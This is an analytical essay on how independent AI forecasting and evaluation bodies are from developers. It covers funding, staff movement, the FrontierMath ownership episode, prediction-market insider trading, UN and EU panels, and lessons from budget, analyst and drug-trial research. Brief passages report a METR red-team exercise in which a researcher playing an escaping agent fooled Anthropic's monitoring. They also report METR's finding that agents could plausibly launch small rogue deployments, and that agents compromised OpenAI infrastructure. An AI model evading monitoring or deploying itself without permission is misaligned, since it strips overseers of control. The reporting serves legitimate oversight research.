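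Open Philanthropy has funded both FRI and Metaculus. In February 2025 it awarded FRI $10.08 million over three years, and its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records another $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts. Its records also show five grants to Metaculus totaling about $11.9 million.

Coefficient Giving doesn't build AI, so its grants are not in themselves a tie to a developer. But three of the five organisations receive these grants and could lose funding if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities. Its Forecasting Fund closed on 30 March 2026, although it still makes forecasting grants it considers key through other programmes, including its advanced AI programme.

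Donors can also have ties to developers. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving. Tallinn has supplied most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which supports METR and Epoch AI. All five organisations have therefore received money from a philanthropy whose main backer was an early investor in Anthropic.

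This tie is much weaker than a payment from Anthropic. Someone who invested in 2021 may no longer own shares, and donors who wanted to raise the share price would be unlikely to pay for METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports. The tie does show how hard it is to find money with no connection to the industry. Evaluators can easily follow a rule against owning shares, like the one Anthropic applies, but extending that rule to donors would exclude much of the money now available for this work.

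METR has the most varied funding of the five. It names the Audacious Project, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now accepts no donations from employees of the leading companies.

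Free tokens are harder to give up. METR lists 25 technical staff. If each used $2,400 worth of tokens a day, as OpenAI's median researcher did in October, the tokens would cost $15 million at list prices over a working year of 250 days. METR may use far less than that, but the gift could still be worth more than most of its grants, and the developers could presumably withdraw it. Metaculus has accepted a smaller gift of the same kind. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate Credits for AI Forecasting*, it offered the two companies' credits to people building bots for a $30,000 forecasting tournament.

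Two of the organisations keep some of their finances private. The AI Futures Project's About page mentions "a major individual donor" without naming them, so outsiders can't check whether that person owns shares in an AI company. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists lab relationships and funding among the subjects that staff sort into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. There are good reasons for this, since a donor may want privacy and a developer may be discussing a test of an unannounced model. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it hasn't been able to resolve.

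### Where the staff come from and where they go

Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, used to work on governance at OpenAI. According to the encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, he risked losing about $2 million in shares when he left, but confirmed in May 2024 that he still had them. If he has kept them since, he has a financial interest in OpenAI's success while he campaigns for a pause that would presumably hurt the company. The shares seem to have had little influence on his forecasts, though Anthropic's rule for evaluators would exclude anyone in that position.

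Independence from developers also doesn't make a forecaster neutral. Thomas Larsen, one of the AI Futures Project's research leads, founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and is the lead author of a scenario that recommends policies to the American government. Someone who wants governments to act has a reason to prefer alarming dates. Epoch AI tries to avoid this incentive by making no policy recommendations, though its staff can give their own opinions.

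METR recruits from the same small field. Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, left OpenAI in 2025. WIRED reported that he had complained to colleagues that OpenAI's economic research was turning into advocacy. Greenblatt, whose estimates of Anthropic's speed-up earlier served as an outside check on the company's own, now works at METR too. People like these know which questions to ask a developer, but if several of them join one organisation, the public loses some of the disagreement it had when they worked separately.

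Staff also move towards the industry. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, described two groups that had left. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder, started Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Tamay Besiroglu, another co-founder, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which makes data for training AI to do people's jobs. Sevilla considered such departures natural. But AI developers are the obvious customers for training data, so an employee thinking of founding a company like Mechanize has a reason not to annoy them, and rules about donations and shares wouldn't address that.

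### FrontierMath

The most serious known failure of independence at any of these organisations happened at Epoch AI, and Besiroglu had to answer for it before he left. In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who contributed didn't know that an AI company had paid for the work. The contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email the problems or write them in online editors, so that AI companies couldn't train models on them.

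OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. It owned them and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot version.

The public learned of OpenAI's involvement in stages. Epoch AI's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing that involvement. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before it presented its new model, o3, on 20 December. OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems, when most rival models solved about 2 per cent. The same day, Epoch AI added a sentence to the fifth version of its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The sentence did not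 mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

In January 2025 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, gathered information about the funding in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Besiroglu replied there that Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said the company had agreed, only verbally, not to train on them. One reader offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse to put this in writing. Another, who had contributed problems, wasn't sure a written promise would help, because outsiders would have no obvious way to tell whether OpenAI had kept it.

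Epoch AI's accounts of the secrecy differ slightly. Besiroglu wrote that the contract prevented the organisation from disclosing who funded the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later said that it could always have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true if Epoch AI was allowed to mention a sponsor but not to name it. In that case, the contract does not explain why many contributors never heard that there was a sponsor.

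OpenAI could have benefited from its access without breaking its promise. Suppose it had 20 experimental versions of a model, each able to solve 10 per cent of problems like these. On a set of 300, a typical version's score would be about 1.7 percentage points too high or too low by chance. If OpenAI tested all 20 and kept the one with the highest score, that score would be about 13 per cent on average, even though the version was no better than the others and had not trained on the problems. A developer can repeat this every time it changes a model. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so, but several people on LessWrong were more worried about this kind of selection than about training. Others thought the benchmark was worth having anyway, because the public would learn more from it than OpenAI would gain.

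A hold-out set, a group of problems whose solutions the developer has never seen, would have let outsiders check OpenAI's result. Besiroglu referred to one in his reply, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that it was still under development. He said he personally believed OpenAI's score but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch AI had run its own test. So nobody else could confirm the result when OpenAI announced it. Gary Marcus, quoted by Meyer (2025) in Fortune, wanted OpenAI to explain what it had seen and how it had used it. Without that transparency, he argued, "we should not take them seriously."

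Epoch AI published its own result for o3, a score of about 10 per cent, on 18 April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* gave two innocent explanations for the gap between this score and OpenAI's: OpenAI had used a prerelease version of the model in December, and the benchmark had changed since then. The gap therefore isn't proof that OpenAI misused its access. But by April, OpenAI's figure had been public for four months. Some participants in the AI Digest's survey could see it when they predicted the best FrontierMath score for the end of 2025, so an outside forecast started partly from a number that only OpenAI could have produced.

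Epoch AI promised to tell every contributor about industry funding and access before they took part, to name the sponsors whenever it released a benchmark, and to keep ownership of future benchmarks so that all AI companies had access on equal terms. FrontierMath itself has changed less, because OpenAI still owns what it paid for. When Epoch AI added a harder level, Tier 4, it gave OpenAI 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions and held back the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark after a large update in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

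That update also corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Keeping a benchmark private keeps it out of training data, but few people can then find its mistakes. OpenAI was the only AI company that could find errors by comparing its models' answers with the official solutions.

Epoch AI admitted the mistake within days, published the terms and later reported a result well below that of its sponsor, OpenAI. An organisation that OpenAI controlled would be very unlikely to do that, which is reassuring. But the late disclosure harmed contributors who might have refused to take part had they known the terms, and readers who judged o3's score in December without knowing who owned the test.

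### Whose questions, whose measures

FRI avoids most of these problems by asking people what they expect instead of testing models. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) every month. Because the same people answer for years, FRI will eventually be able to tell who was right and what those people believe about other subjects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning of.

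Independence from the companies hasn't made the panel's forecasts accurate. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The section had only 15 problems, so that score meant solving five. But the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

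The panel's experts also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

FRI publishes the wording of its questions, which lets outsiders catch errors in how it reports the answers. In one question, FRI asked panellists to predict what percentage of their fellow panellists would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent, which FRI's report at first presented as the probability of the scenario itself. But panellists could all be certain that 23 per cent would choose "rapid" without thinking the scenario had a 23 per cent chance of being true. A reader objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and FRI changed the report. Outsiders cannot make this kind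 of correction when most of the important evidence is secret, as it is in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Many of the panel's questions use other organisations' measures. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), includes a question about the length of the tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests. METR also built a benchmark with Epoch AI, called MirrorCode, in which agents have to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Sharing measures makes forecasts easier to compare, but a flaw in METR's method would affect its own results, the AI Futures Project's models that build on those results, and FRI's questions. If all three agreed, readers could mistake one piece of evidence for three.

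Developers also depend on outsiders' measures. OpenAI sorts its research tasks with a taxonomy that Epoch AI designed, and Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's capability index and its scale of automation. A company can't redefine success as easily when someone else maintains the scale. But Anthropic supplied the scores for its unreleased models and judged for itself how much of its research Claude led. Using Epoch AI's scale may make those figures look more independent than they are.

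METR has had the best access to evidence that developers don't publish. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and asked how the companies used them. One researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing an AI agent trying to escape notice, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the monitors would almost certainly have caught the researcher if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read an AI's written reasoning. In return for this access, METR wrote a private report for each company and let the companies approve the use of non-public evidence, according to its posts about the project.

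Epoch AI has been more reluctant than METR to accept confidentiality agreements. In 2025 it was considering whether to test models before their release, but worried that such agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned. METR therefore sees more than Epoch AI but can publish only part of it, whereas Epoch AI can publish nearly everything it sees. Having both is more useful than having two of either, because most readers can check METR's private evidence only against Epoch AI's public trends.

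### Insiders on prediction markets

Metaculus forecasters compete for points. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts for money. A contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30 per cent. Suppose an employee of an AI company knows that a new model will come out on Thursday, and contracts on a release that week are trading at 30 cents. She can buy 10,000 contracts for $3,000 and collect $10,000. Her purchases also push the price up, which makes the market's forecast more accurate.

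WIRED's *OpenAI Fires an Employee Over Prediction Market Insider Trading* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI didn't disclose the trades. There may have been many others. Polymarket's traders are anonymous, but its records are public, and Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 suspicious positions on events connected with OpenAI. Shortly before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of more than $300,000 on the right outcome. This pattern suggests insider trading, but a new account can also belong to someone who guessed well.

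Some economists welcome insiders in prediction markets because they make prices more accurate. But they also make the forecast less independent, because the price then depends on evidence from inside the developer, and nobody reading the price can tell. A jump from 30 to 80 per cent might come from a leak, a rumour or one wealthy enthusiast. Insiders can also influence the outcome. An engineer who has bet against a launch this month might delay it by finding another bug to fix. And if outsiders keep losing to people with private knowledge, they have less reason to trade, which leaves the market with fewer independent opinions.

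Inside information is the biggest problem for questions that a few people can already answer, such as release dates. No employee knows what year AI will be able to do all of a company's research, so inside information helps much less with that question. Long-range markets have a different weakness, since traders have to lock up their money for years.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Member states appoint them from a shortlist drawn up by the Secretary-General. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so a developer can have at most two employees on the panel. The panel must summarize existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in a yearly report, which should inform policy without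 prescribing it. It doesn't run tests or make forecasts of its own.

The panel published a preliminary report in the summer of 2026. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) pointed out an inconsistency in that report. The panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. But its account of what AI can do relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, including benchmark scores and how quickly the length of tasks agents can complete is growing. Tucker and colleagues thought the panel should at least have explained how it corrected for this.

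They are right about the explanation, though "close to developers" covers very different cases. The best-known estimates of how fast those tasks are getting longer come from METR, which takes no money from AI companies. A benchmark score that a developer reports for its own model deserves more suspicion. The panel could have distinguished these cases by noting beside each figure who ran the test and who paid for it. But the panel was reviewing existing research, so it couldn't use independent evidence where none existed, and leaving out developers' results would have made its picture of AI badly out of date.

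The critics had other complaints about the panel's independence. The panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not say how much each had given or on what conditions. It published no declarations of its members' interests, whereas the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations. The panel also noted that no member endorsed every point in the report, but did not show where they disagreed. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

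A panel can be entirely free of developers and still soften its conclusions for the governments that appointed it. Member states appoint the AI panel, a UN office with its own policy mandate hosts its secretariat, and its reports have to be ready for a diplomatic meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments approve the summary of its reports line by line. The critics couldn't tell whether governments could also edit the AI panel's work.

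Tucker and colleagues have connections of their own, which they and their publisher disclosed. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

### The International AI Safety Report and the EU's panel

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and has a similar task. Countries nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report decide what goes into it. This protects the text from government influence better than line-by-line approval by governments would. However, like the UN panel, the report summarises existing research, and much of that comes from developers. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by pointing out the limits of benchmarks.

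The two bodies are also not fully independent of each other, because Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and sits on the UN panel. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they shared no members. Tucker and colleagues also observe that the UN panel's emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk resembles the research interests of its most prominent members.

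The EU has the strictest written rule. Its AI Act established a scientific panel to help enforce the law, for example by advising on which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. The panel can also warn the AI Office about a particular model. Its experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and they must publish a declaration of interests. The AI Office must also "actively manage" possible conflicts of interest.

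In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties urged the European Commission, which had not yet chosen the panel, to exclude anyone with a conflict of interest rather than try to manage conflicts. They argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and university research to influence regulators indirectly. They suggested that experts with conflicts join a separate advisory forum instead. They also warned that AI companies could challenge decisions about their models by questioning the experts' impartiality. In March 2024, the EU's highest court had ruled against the Commission in a similar case about experts who advised on a medicine.

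Their argument is weak on the supply of neutral experts. They quoted an American official who thought truly neutral academic experts were becoming rare in many fields, but also assured the Commission that it would have no difficulty finding enough of them. Both claims could be true, since the EU and its members fund many researchers. But if neutral experts are rare, a strict rule may leave the panel short of people who understand how companies train their most advanced models, and more dependent on what the companies tell it. Their legal argument is stronger, because a decision protects nobody if a court later overturns it, and avoiding that may be worth losing a few good experts.

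The rule also leaves open what counts as independence. A professor who works part-time for Google is clearly not independent. The answer is less clear for a professor whose students have Google scholarships, whose laboratory uses donated computing power, or who left OpenAI a year ago. A strict enough ban on such ties would exclude many of METR's staff.

### Who makes forecasts, and who has to

Only some of these bodies make forecasts that give probabilities or dates. FRI, Metaculus and the AI Futures Project do so regularly. Epoch AI mostly measures trends, though it sometimes extends them, as in its work on how much electricity AI training will need. METR assesses the present and occasionally adds a forecast without a number, which can be a useful warning but can't be given a Brier score. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment",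 one running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

The public panels mainly assess AI rather than forecast it. The UN panel repeats other people's forecasts, and the EU's panel gives advice about existing models. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report described several possible paths to 2030, from stalled to accelerating progress, without giving the probability of each. The bodies with the most public authority therefore don't produce forecasts that anyone can grade, and the groups that produce such forecasts depend on a handful of private donors.

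In Europe, some developers have to make forecasts themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must define tiers of systemic risk. If a company bases its tiers on what its models can do, it must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may use surveys or forecasts made with other companies. It must explain its assumptions and the uncertainty of its estimate.

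This duty goes further than the developers' roadmaps because it requires a forecast, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have usually offered targets or warnings. The forecast still isn't independent, because the company defines the tiers and judges when it has reached them. A company could set its next tier so high that it could honestly forecast not reaching it for years. The public may not see the estimate, because signatories give the AI Office their full framework but need only publish a summary, from which they can remove commercially sensitive details. However, the AI Office can keep every estimate and compare it with what happened, and after a few years it could have the long record of developers' forecasts that outsiders lack.

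## The case for and against separate forecasting bodies

Like AI developers, finance ministries have a stake in their own forecasts, because the economic growth they predict determines whether their budgets look sound. Jonung and Larch (2004), in *Improving Fiscal Policy in the EU*, pointed to biased forecasts in several euro countries and proposed assigning forecasting to an authority independent of the ministry and the government.

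A separate body for AI would likewise write its own definitions and publish its own forecasts, with funding that no developer controlled. Companies could still make forecasts, but governments wouldn't have to rely on them when deciding, for example, how soon they need a way to verify a pause.

### Arguments for separation

AI developers can gain from forecasting either fast or slow progress, depending on the audience. A company that is raising money benefits when investors expect rapid progress. The same company has a reason to find slow progress when it checks itself against a safety threshold, because crossing the threshold commits it to expensive security and monitoring. Readers therefore can't correct for the incentive by adjusting every developer's forecast in the same direction.

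An AI developer could give investors and regulators different impressions of its progress without saying anything false. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's acceleration, for instance, ran from 1.5 to 2.8. From those numbers, a company could tell investors that its rate of progress might have nearly tripled, and tell a regulator that nobody had firmly established even a doubling. The closest real example is Anthropic's August risk report, which placed the company below its threshold more confidently in public than in private.

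Developers can reply that an incentive isn't proof of bias, and that they sometimes publish things that hurt them. OpenAI disclosed that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and Anthropic invited METR in. The developers' forecasting record doesn't settle whether they are biased, because their errors have gone in both directions. Changing incentives could produce that pattern, but so could honest attempts to forecast something difficult. Readers who can't tell which explanation is right have a reason to want another source, even if every developer is honest.

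A developer can also change the question it is forecasting, as OpenAI did when it left faster research out of its definition of a research intern. An outside body could record the original wording and grade the forecast on it. Companies can get some of this benefit while still making their own forecasts if they use outsiders' definitions, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with Epoch AI's scales. However, they can drop the scales at any time.

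Outsiders also can't check most of what a developer reports about its own research. METR could correct Anthropic's public risk report only because the company had let it see internal data. A separate forecasting body without that access would have had little more than the public report to work from. This is therefore mainly an argument for access, but separation also matters because access is less useful if the people who have it depend on the company.

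Some decisions need a forecast that competitors will accept. Suppose five developers agree to slow down once AI is within a year of doing all their research. Each developer would have a reason to say that the others had reached that point and to deny having reached it itself, so only an outsider could settle the argument.

Both parties use the forecasts of America's Congressional Budget Office (CBO). *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) describes how politicians gave tax cuts false expiry dates to force the CBO to forecast a small loss of revenue, while openly intending to extend the cuts. Frankel presents this as a weakness of independent forecasters, but it is also evidence that the CBO's figures matter, because nobody would bother to game a forecast that their opponents ignored. However, the CBO serves a single legislature, and it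 would be much harder to create a body that both American and Chinese companies trusted.

### Arguments against

The most practical objection to separate forecasting bodies is that outsiders lack data. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in the training workloads it examined fell by 59 per cent in a week. An outsider who knew only about the restriction might have forecast a large slowdown. But researchers moved most of the work to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline, and by OpenAI's figures the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Forecasters would want this information to estimate the effect of a future pause, and only OpenAI could have provided it.

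Outsiders may lack current expertise too. The people who best understand how companies train the newest models work for those companies, and their knowledge goes out of date soon after they leave. A separate body would have to keep recruiting from developers, and these recruits would bring their shares, friendships and career hopes with them.

One reply is that developers' forecasts haven't been clearly better, despite their better information. Another is that this advantage matters more for some questions than others. Outsiders can forecast benchmark scores, sales or the effect of AI on employment fairly well from public data, but they are at a much greater disadvantage in estimating how quickly AI is speeding up a company's research.

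Publishing the details might also help rivals, which was part of Anthropic's defence of its redactions. A forecasting body could address this by publishing its estimates but keeping its methods secret. Statistical offices similarly publish industry totals without revealing any one firm's figures.

Reporting only averages conceals less in an industry with few leading firms. Suppose a forecasting body reports that three developers' research is, on average, 1.8 times as fast as it was a year ago. A developer that knows its own figure is 1.4 can work out that the other two average 2.0, and may decide to speed up its research.

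But secrecy can also make rivals hurry. In the 1970s, Soviet analysts could not find an economic justification for the American Space Shuttle, suspected a hidden military purpose, and recommended building something similar. A competitor who reads that Anthropic has redacted the explanation of its acceleration may similarly conclude that there is a secret worth pursuing.

Outside forecasters have incentives of their own. Universities and think tanks get more attention and money when a technology looks both important and dangerous. Even a forecaster with no financial interest may worry about blame. Suppose it is predicting when an event will happen, and expects three times as much blame for each year its date is too late as for each year it is too early. It then minimizes its expected blame by publishing the date by which it gives the event a 25 per cent chance. If it sees a 25 per cent chance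 by 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by 2031, it will publish 2028.

The European Commission's budget forecasts show that a formally separate forecaster can still be biased. The Commission doesn't belong to any national government, yet its forecasts for euro countries have been too optimistic when a deficit was approaching 3 per cent of GDP, the limit beyond which those countries risk fines. Its forecasts for countries outside the euro, which didn't face fines, have not had this bias. Forecasters who would have to enforce the consequences of a forecast may therefore share the incentives of those they oversee. This is a reason to keep AI forecasting separate from the regulator as well as from the developers.

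The usual reply is to have several forecasting bodies with different funders and to publish their scores. That would be sensible, but it would take years for enough questions to resolve to compare the bodies.

The remaining objection is that people may trust an official forecast more than it deserves. A government that had relied on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in late 2025 would have expected one advance in AI programming to come almost five years later than it did. An official forecast could also crowd out other forecasts, so that everyone makes the same mistake.

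The harm a poor forecast can do depends on its legal status. Belgium and the Netherlands require their governments to use an independent body's forecasts to prepare the budget. Several other European countries only require the government to explain any disagreement with the forecasts. The weaker duty seems better suited to AI until some forecaster has a good record, because it would let a minister depart from a poor forecast as long as they gave reasons.

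### Evidence from government budgets

Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, most of them European. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) extended the data and focused on the 17 European countries with at least ten years of forecasts. The table shows how over-optimistic the forecasts were on average, as a percentage of GDP for budgets and in percentage points for growth.

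| Official forecast | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, 33 countries | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Economic growth, 33 countries | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Budget balance, 17 European countries | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

The bias grew with the length of the forecast, probably because uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. It was also larger in booms, when governments tended to assume the boom would continue.

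The most relevant result for AI concerns the euro countries' deficit limit of 3 per cent of GDP. Frankel and Schreger compared European governments whose deficits were already above that level. After controlling for the year and the state of the economy, they found that euro governments' forecasts for the following year were more optimistic than those of the other governments by about 1.7 per cent of GDP. Euro governments over the limit tended to forecast that they would soon be back under it, which was easier than cutting spending. A developer close to a safety threshold faces a similar temptation to adjust its forecast.

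Government forecasts can also be too pessimistic. Canada overestimated its deficits between 1994 and 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. The direction of the bias seems to depend on what a government would lose by being wrong, which supports the claim that a developer's incentives can bias its forecasts in either direction.

There is less evidence that independent forecasters solve the problem. Frankel's main example is Chile. Under a system introduced in 2000, one panel of experts judges each year how far the economy is from its long-run trend, and another estimates the medium-term price of copper, the country's main export. The government has to set its budget accordingly. Chile's official forecasts had no optimistic bias, and on average its budgets turned out 1.4 per cent of GDP better than forecast a year earlier. But that average covers a period starting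 in 1977, more than two thirds of which came before the panels existed, so it can't show how much difference they made.

Frankel and Schreger found a smaller bias in euro countries that had created an independent institution to provide forecasts. But countries that manage their budgets carefully may also be more likely to create one. Across 27 EU countries, governments with a fiscal council (an independent budget watchdog) haven't made clearly less optimistic growth forecasts than governments without one. The budget forecasts of governments with a council have been more accurate by about one percentage point of GDP, though that estimate is uncertain.

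One possible explanation is that banks and international organisations also forecast growth, so an unrealistic official figure is easy to spot, whereas the government knows far more than anyone else about its own budget. If this is right, a separate AI forecaster would be most useful on questions about developers' internal research, though it would also find those questions the hardest to answer.

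Reform can also overcorrect. *Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased?* (2020) reports that official growth forecasts became too pessimistic under the stricter EU rules of the 2010s and suggests that obstacles to independent institutions' work may have contributed.

AI forecasting differs from the work of fiscal councils in two major ways. Statistical offices measure GDP every quarter by an agreed method, so anyone can soon see how wrong a growth forecast was, but no equivalent office measures the pace of AI research. Many fiscal councils also have a legal right to the government's data, while AI forecasters have no such right to developers' data.

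### Evidence from share recommendations

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank known as the lead underwriter prices and sells them. Analysts at the same bank then often advise investors on whether to buy. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, tested two theories about that advice. One is that the analysts give better advice because the bank has studied the company closely and they know more than others. The other is that they are too positive because the bank wants to keep a client happy.

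A study of 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991 found 214 buy recommendations, 112 from the lead underwriter's analysts, who were better informed, and 102 from analysts elsewhere. A year later, returns on the shares that underwriters' analysts had recommended were 5.3 per cent behind those of similar-sized companies on average, while returns on the shares that other analysts had recommended were 13.1 per cent ahead.

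Underwriters' recommendations seem to have done worse because underwriters stepped in to help when a client's share price was weak. In the 30 days before a recommendation, shares had risen by 4.1 per cent relative to similar companies when an unconnected analyst recommended them, but had fallen by 1.6 per cent when the underwriter did. The difference in performance can't be due to underwriters having less skilled analysts, because 12 of the 14 main banks did better when they recommended other banks' clients than when they recommended their own.

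Investors noticed the underwriters' conflict of interest but didn't fully allow for it. Shares rose by 2.7 per cent when an underwriter recommended them and by 4.4 per cent when anyone else did, though the difference could be due to chance. Disclosing a conflict of interest, as AI evaluators often do, may therefore not be enough to protect readers.

Bank analysts' optimism about their bank's clients may be sincere, since the bank that wins a client may be the one that thinks most highly of it. Similarly, people who expect rapid AI progress may be more likely to join a developer. Separating forecasters from developers would help even if this optimism is sincere, because outside analysts haven't gone through the same selection.

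Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, defended the conflicted analysts. He argued that companies risked being sued if they shared good inside news directly and it turned out wrong, so banks' recommendations gave investors news they would otherwise have missed. Michaely and Womack found that the shares these analysts recommended went on to do worse than similar ones, which is hard to reconcile with the recommendations carrying good news.

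The conflict may extend beyond existing clients. In *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, Agrawal and Chen (2008) also considered companies whose business a bank might want in future. AI evaluators who hope for a contract or a job are in the same position even before anyone pays them.

Banks differ from AI developers in ways that weaken the comparison. An underwriter nearly always wants the share price to rise, so investors know which way its analysts are likely to be biased. Investors can also check every recommendation against the share price within months. Unconnected analysts could read the client's prospectus and audited accounts, and so learn much of what the underwriter knew. Outsiders know much less about an unreleased AI model, so a developer's better information may outweigh its bias more often than a bank's did.

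### Evidence from drug trials

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combines 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and device makers with studies that had other sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64 per cent of the industry-sponsored ones would. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

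Poor methods don't seem to explain the difference. The reviewers found no difference between the two groups on most standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Industry studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment, but their conclusions agreed with their results less often than in other studies.

The bias probably enters at stages that such checks don't cover. A drug company might compare its product with a weak rival, or describe a modest result enthusiastically. An AI developer could similarly choose the survey question most likely to make AI look useful, then survey its staff flawlessly. Outsiders who review only the methods would miss this bias, which is a good reason for them to help choose the questions.

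Some of the gap in results between company-funded and independent drug trials may be harmless, since a company has little reason to pay for a trial of a drug it expects to fail. Drug trials are also a poor comparison for AI forecasts because a trial has a control group, whereas nobody can observe the same year with and without AI. And a company that wants to sell a new drug has to convince a regulator, which can demand the underlying data, while AI developers face no such requirement for their forecasts.

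Together, the three fields provide strong evidence that forecasters and researchers lean towards answers that benefit them or their sponsors. The evidence that a new institution removes this bias is much weaker, because only the budget studies examined such an institution.

### Six possible designs

| Design | What it would improve | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Panel modelled on the IPCC | Who defines the milestones and publishes the forecast | Access to evidence, which companies would share voluntarily |
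| Pooled funding | An assessor's dependence on one company's money | The industry as a whole still pays, and companies still control access |
| Embedded assessors | Access to evidence | The company invites them and can redact their reports |
| Compulsory disclosure | Regular figures from every company | Companies still measure themselves |
| Legislative subpoenas | Access to evidence that a company refuses to share | They are occasional and depend on politics |
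| Liability to investors | The honesty of what companies tell investors | Understated progress, and companies that stop making forecasts |

None of these designs addresses all four ties between forecasters and developers, but some would work well together.

### A climate panel for AI

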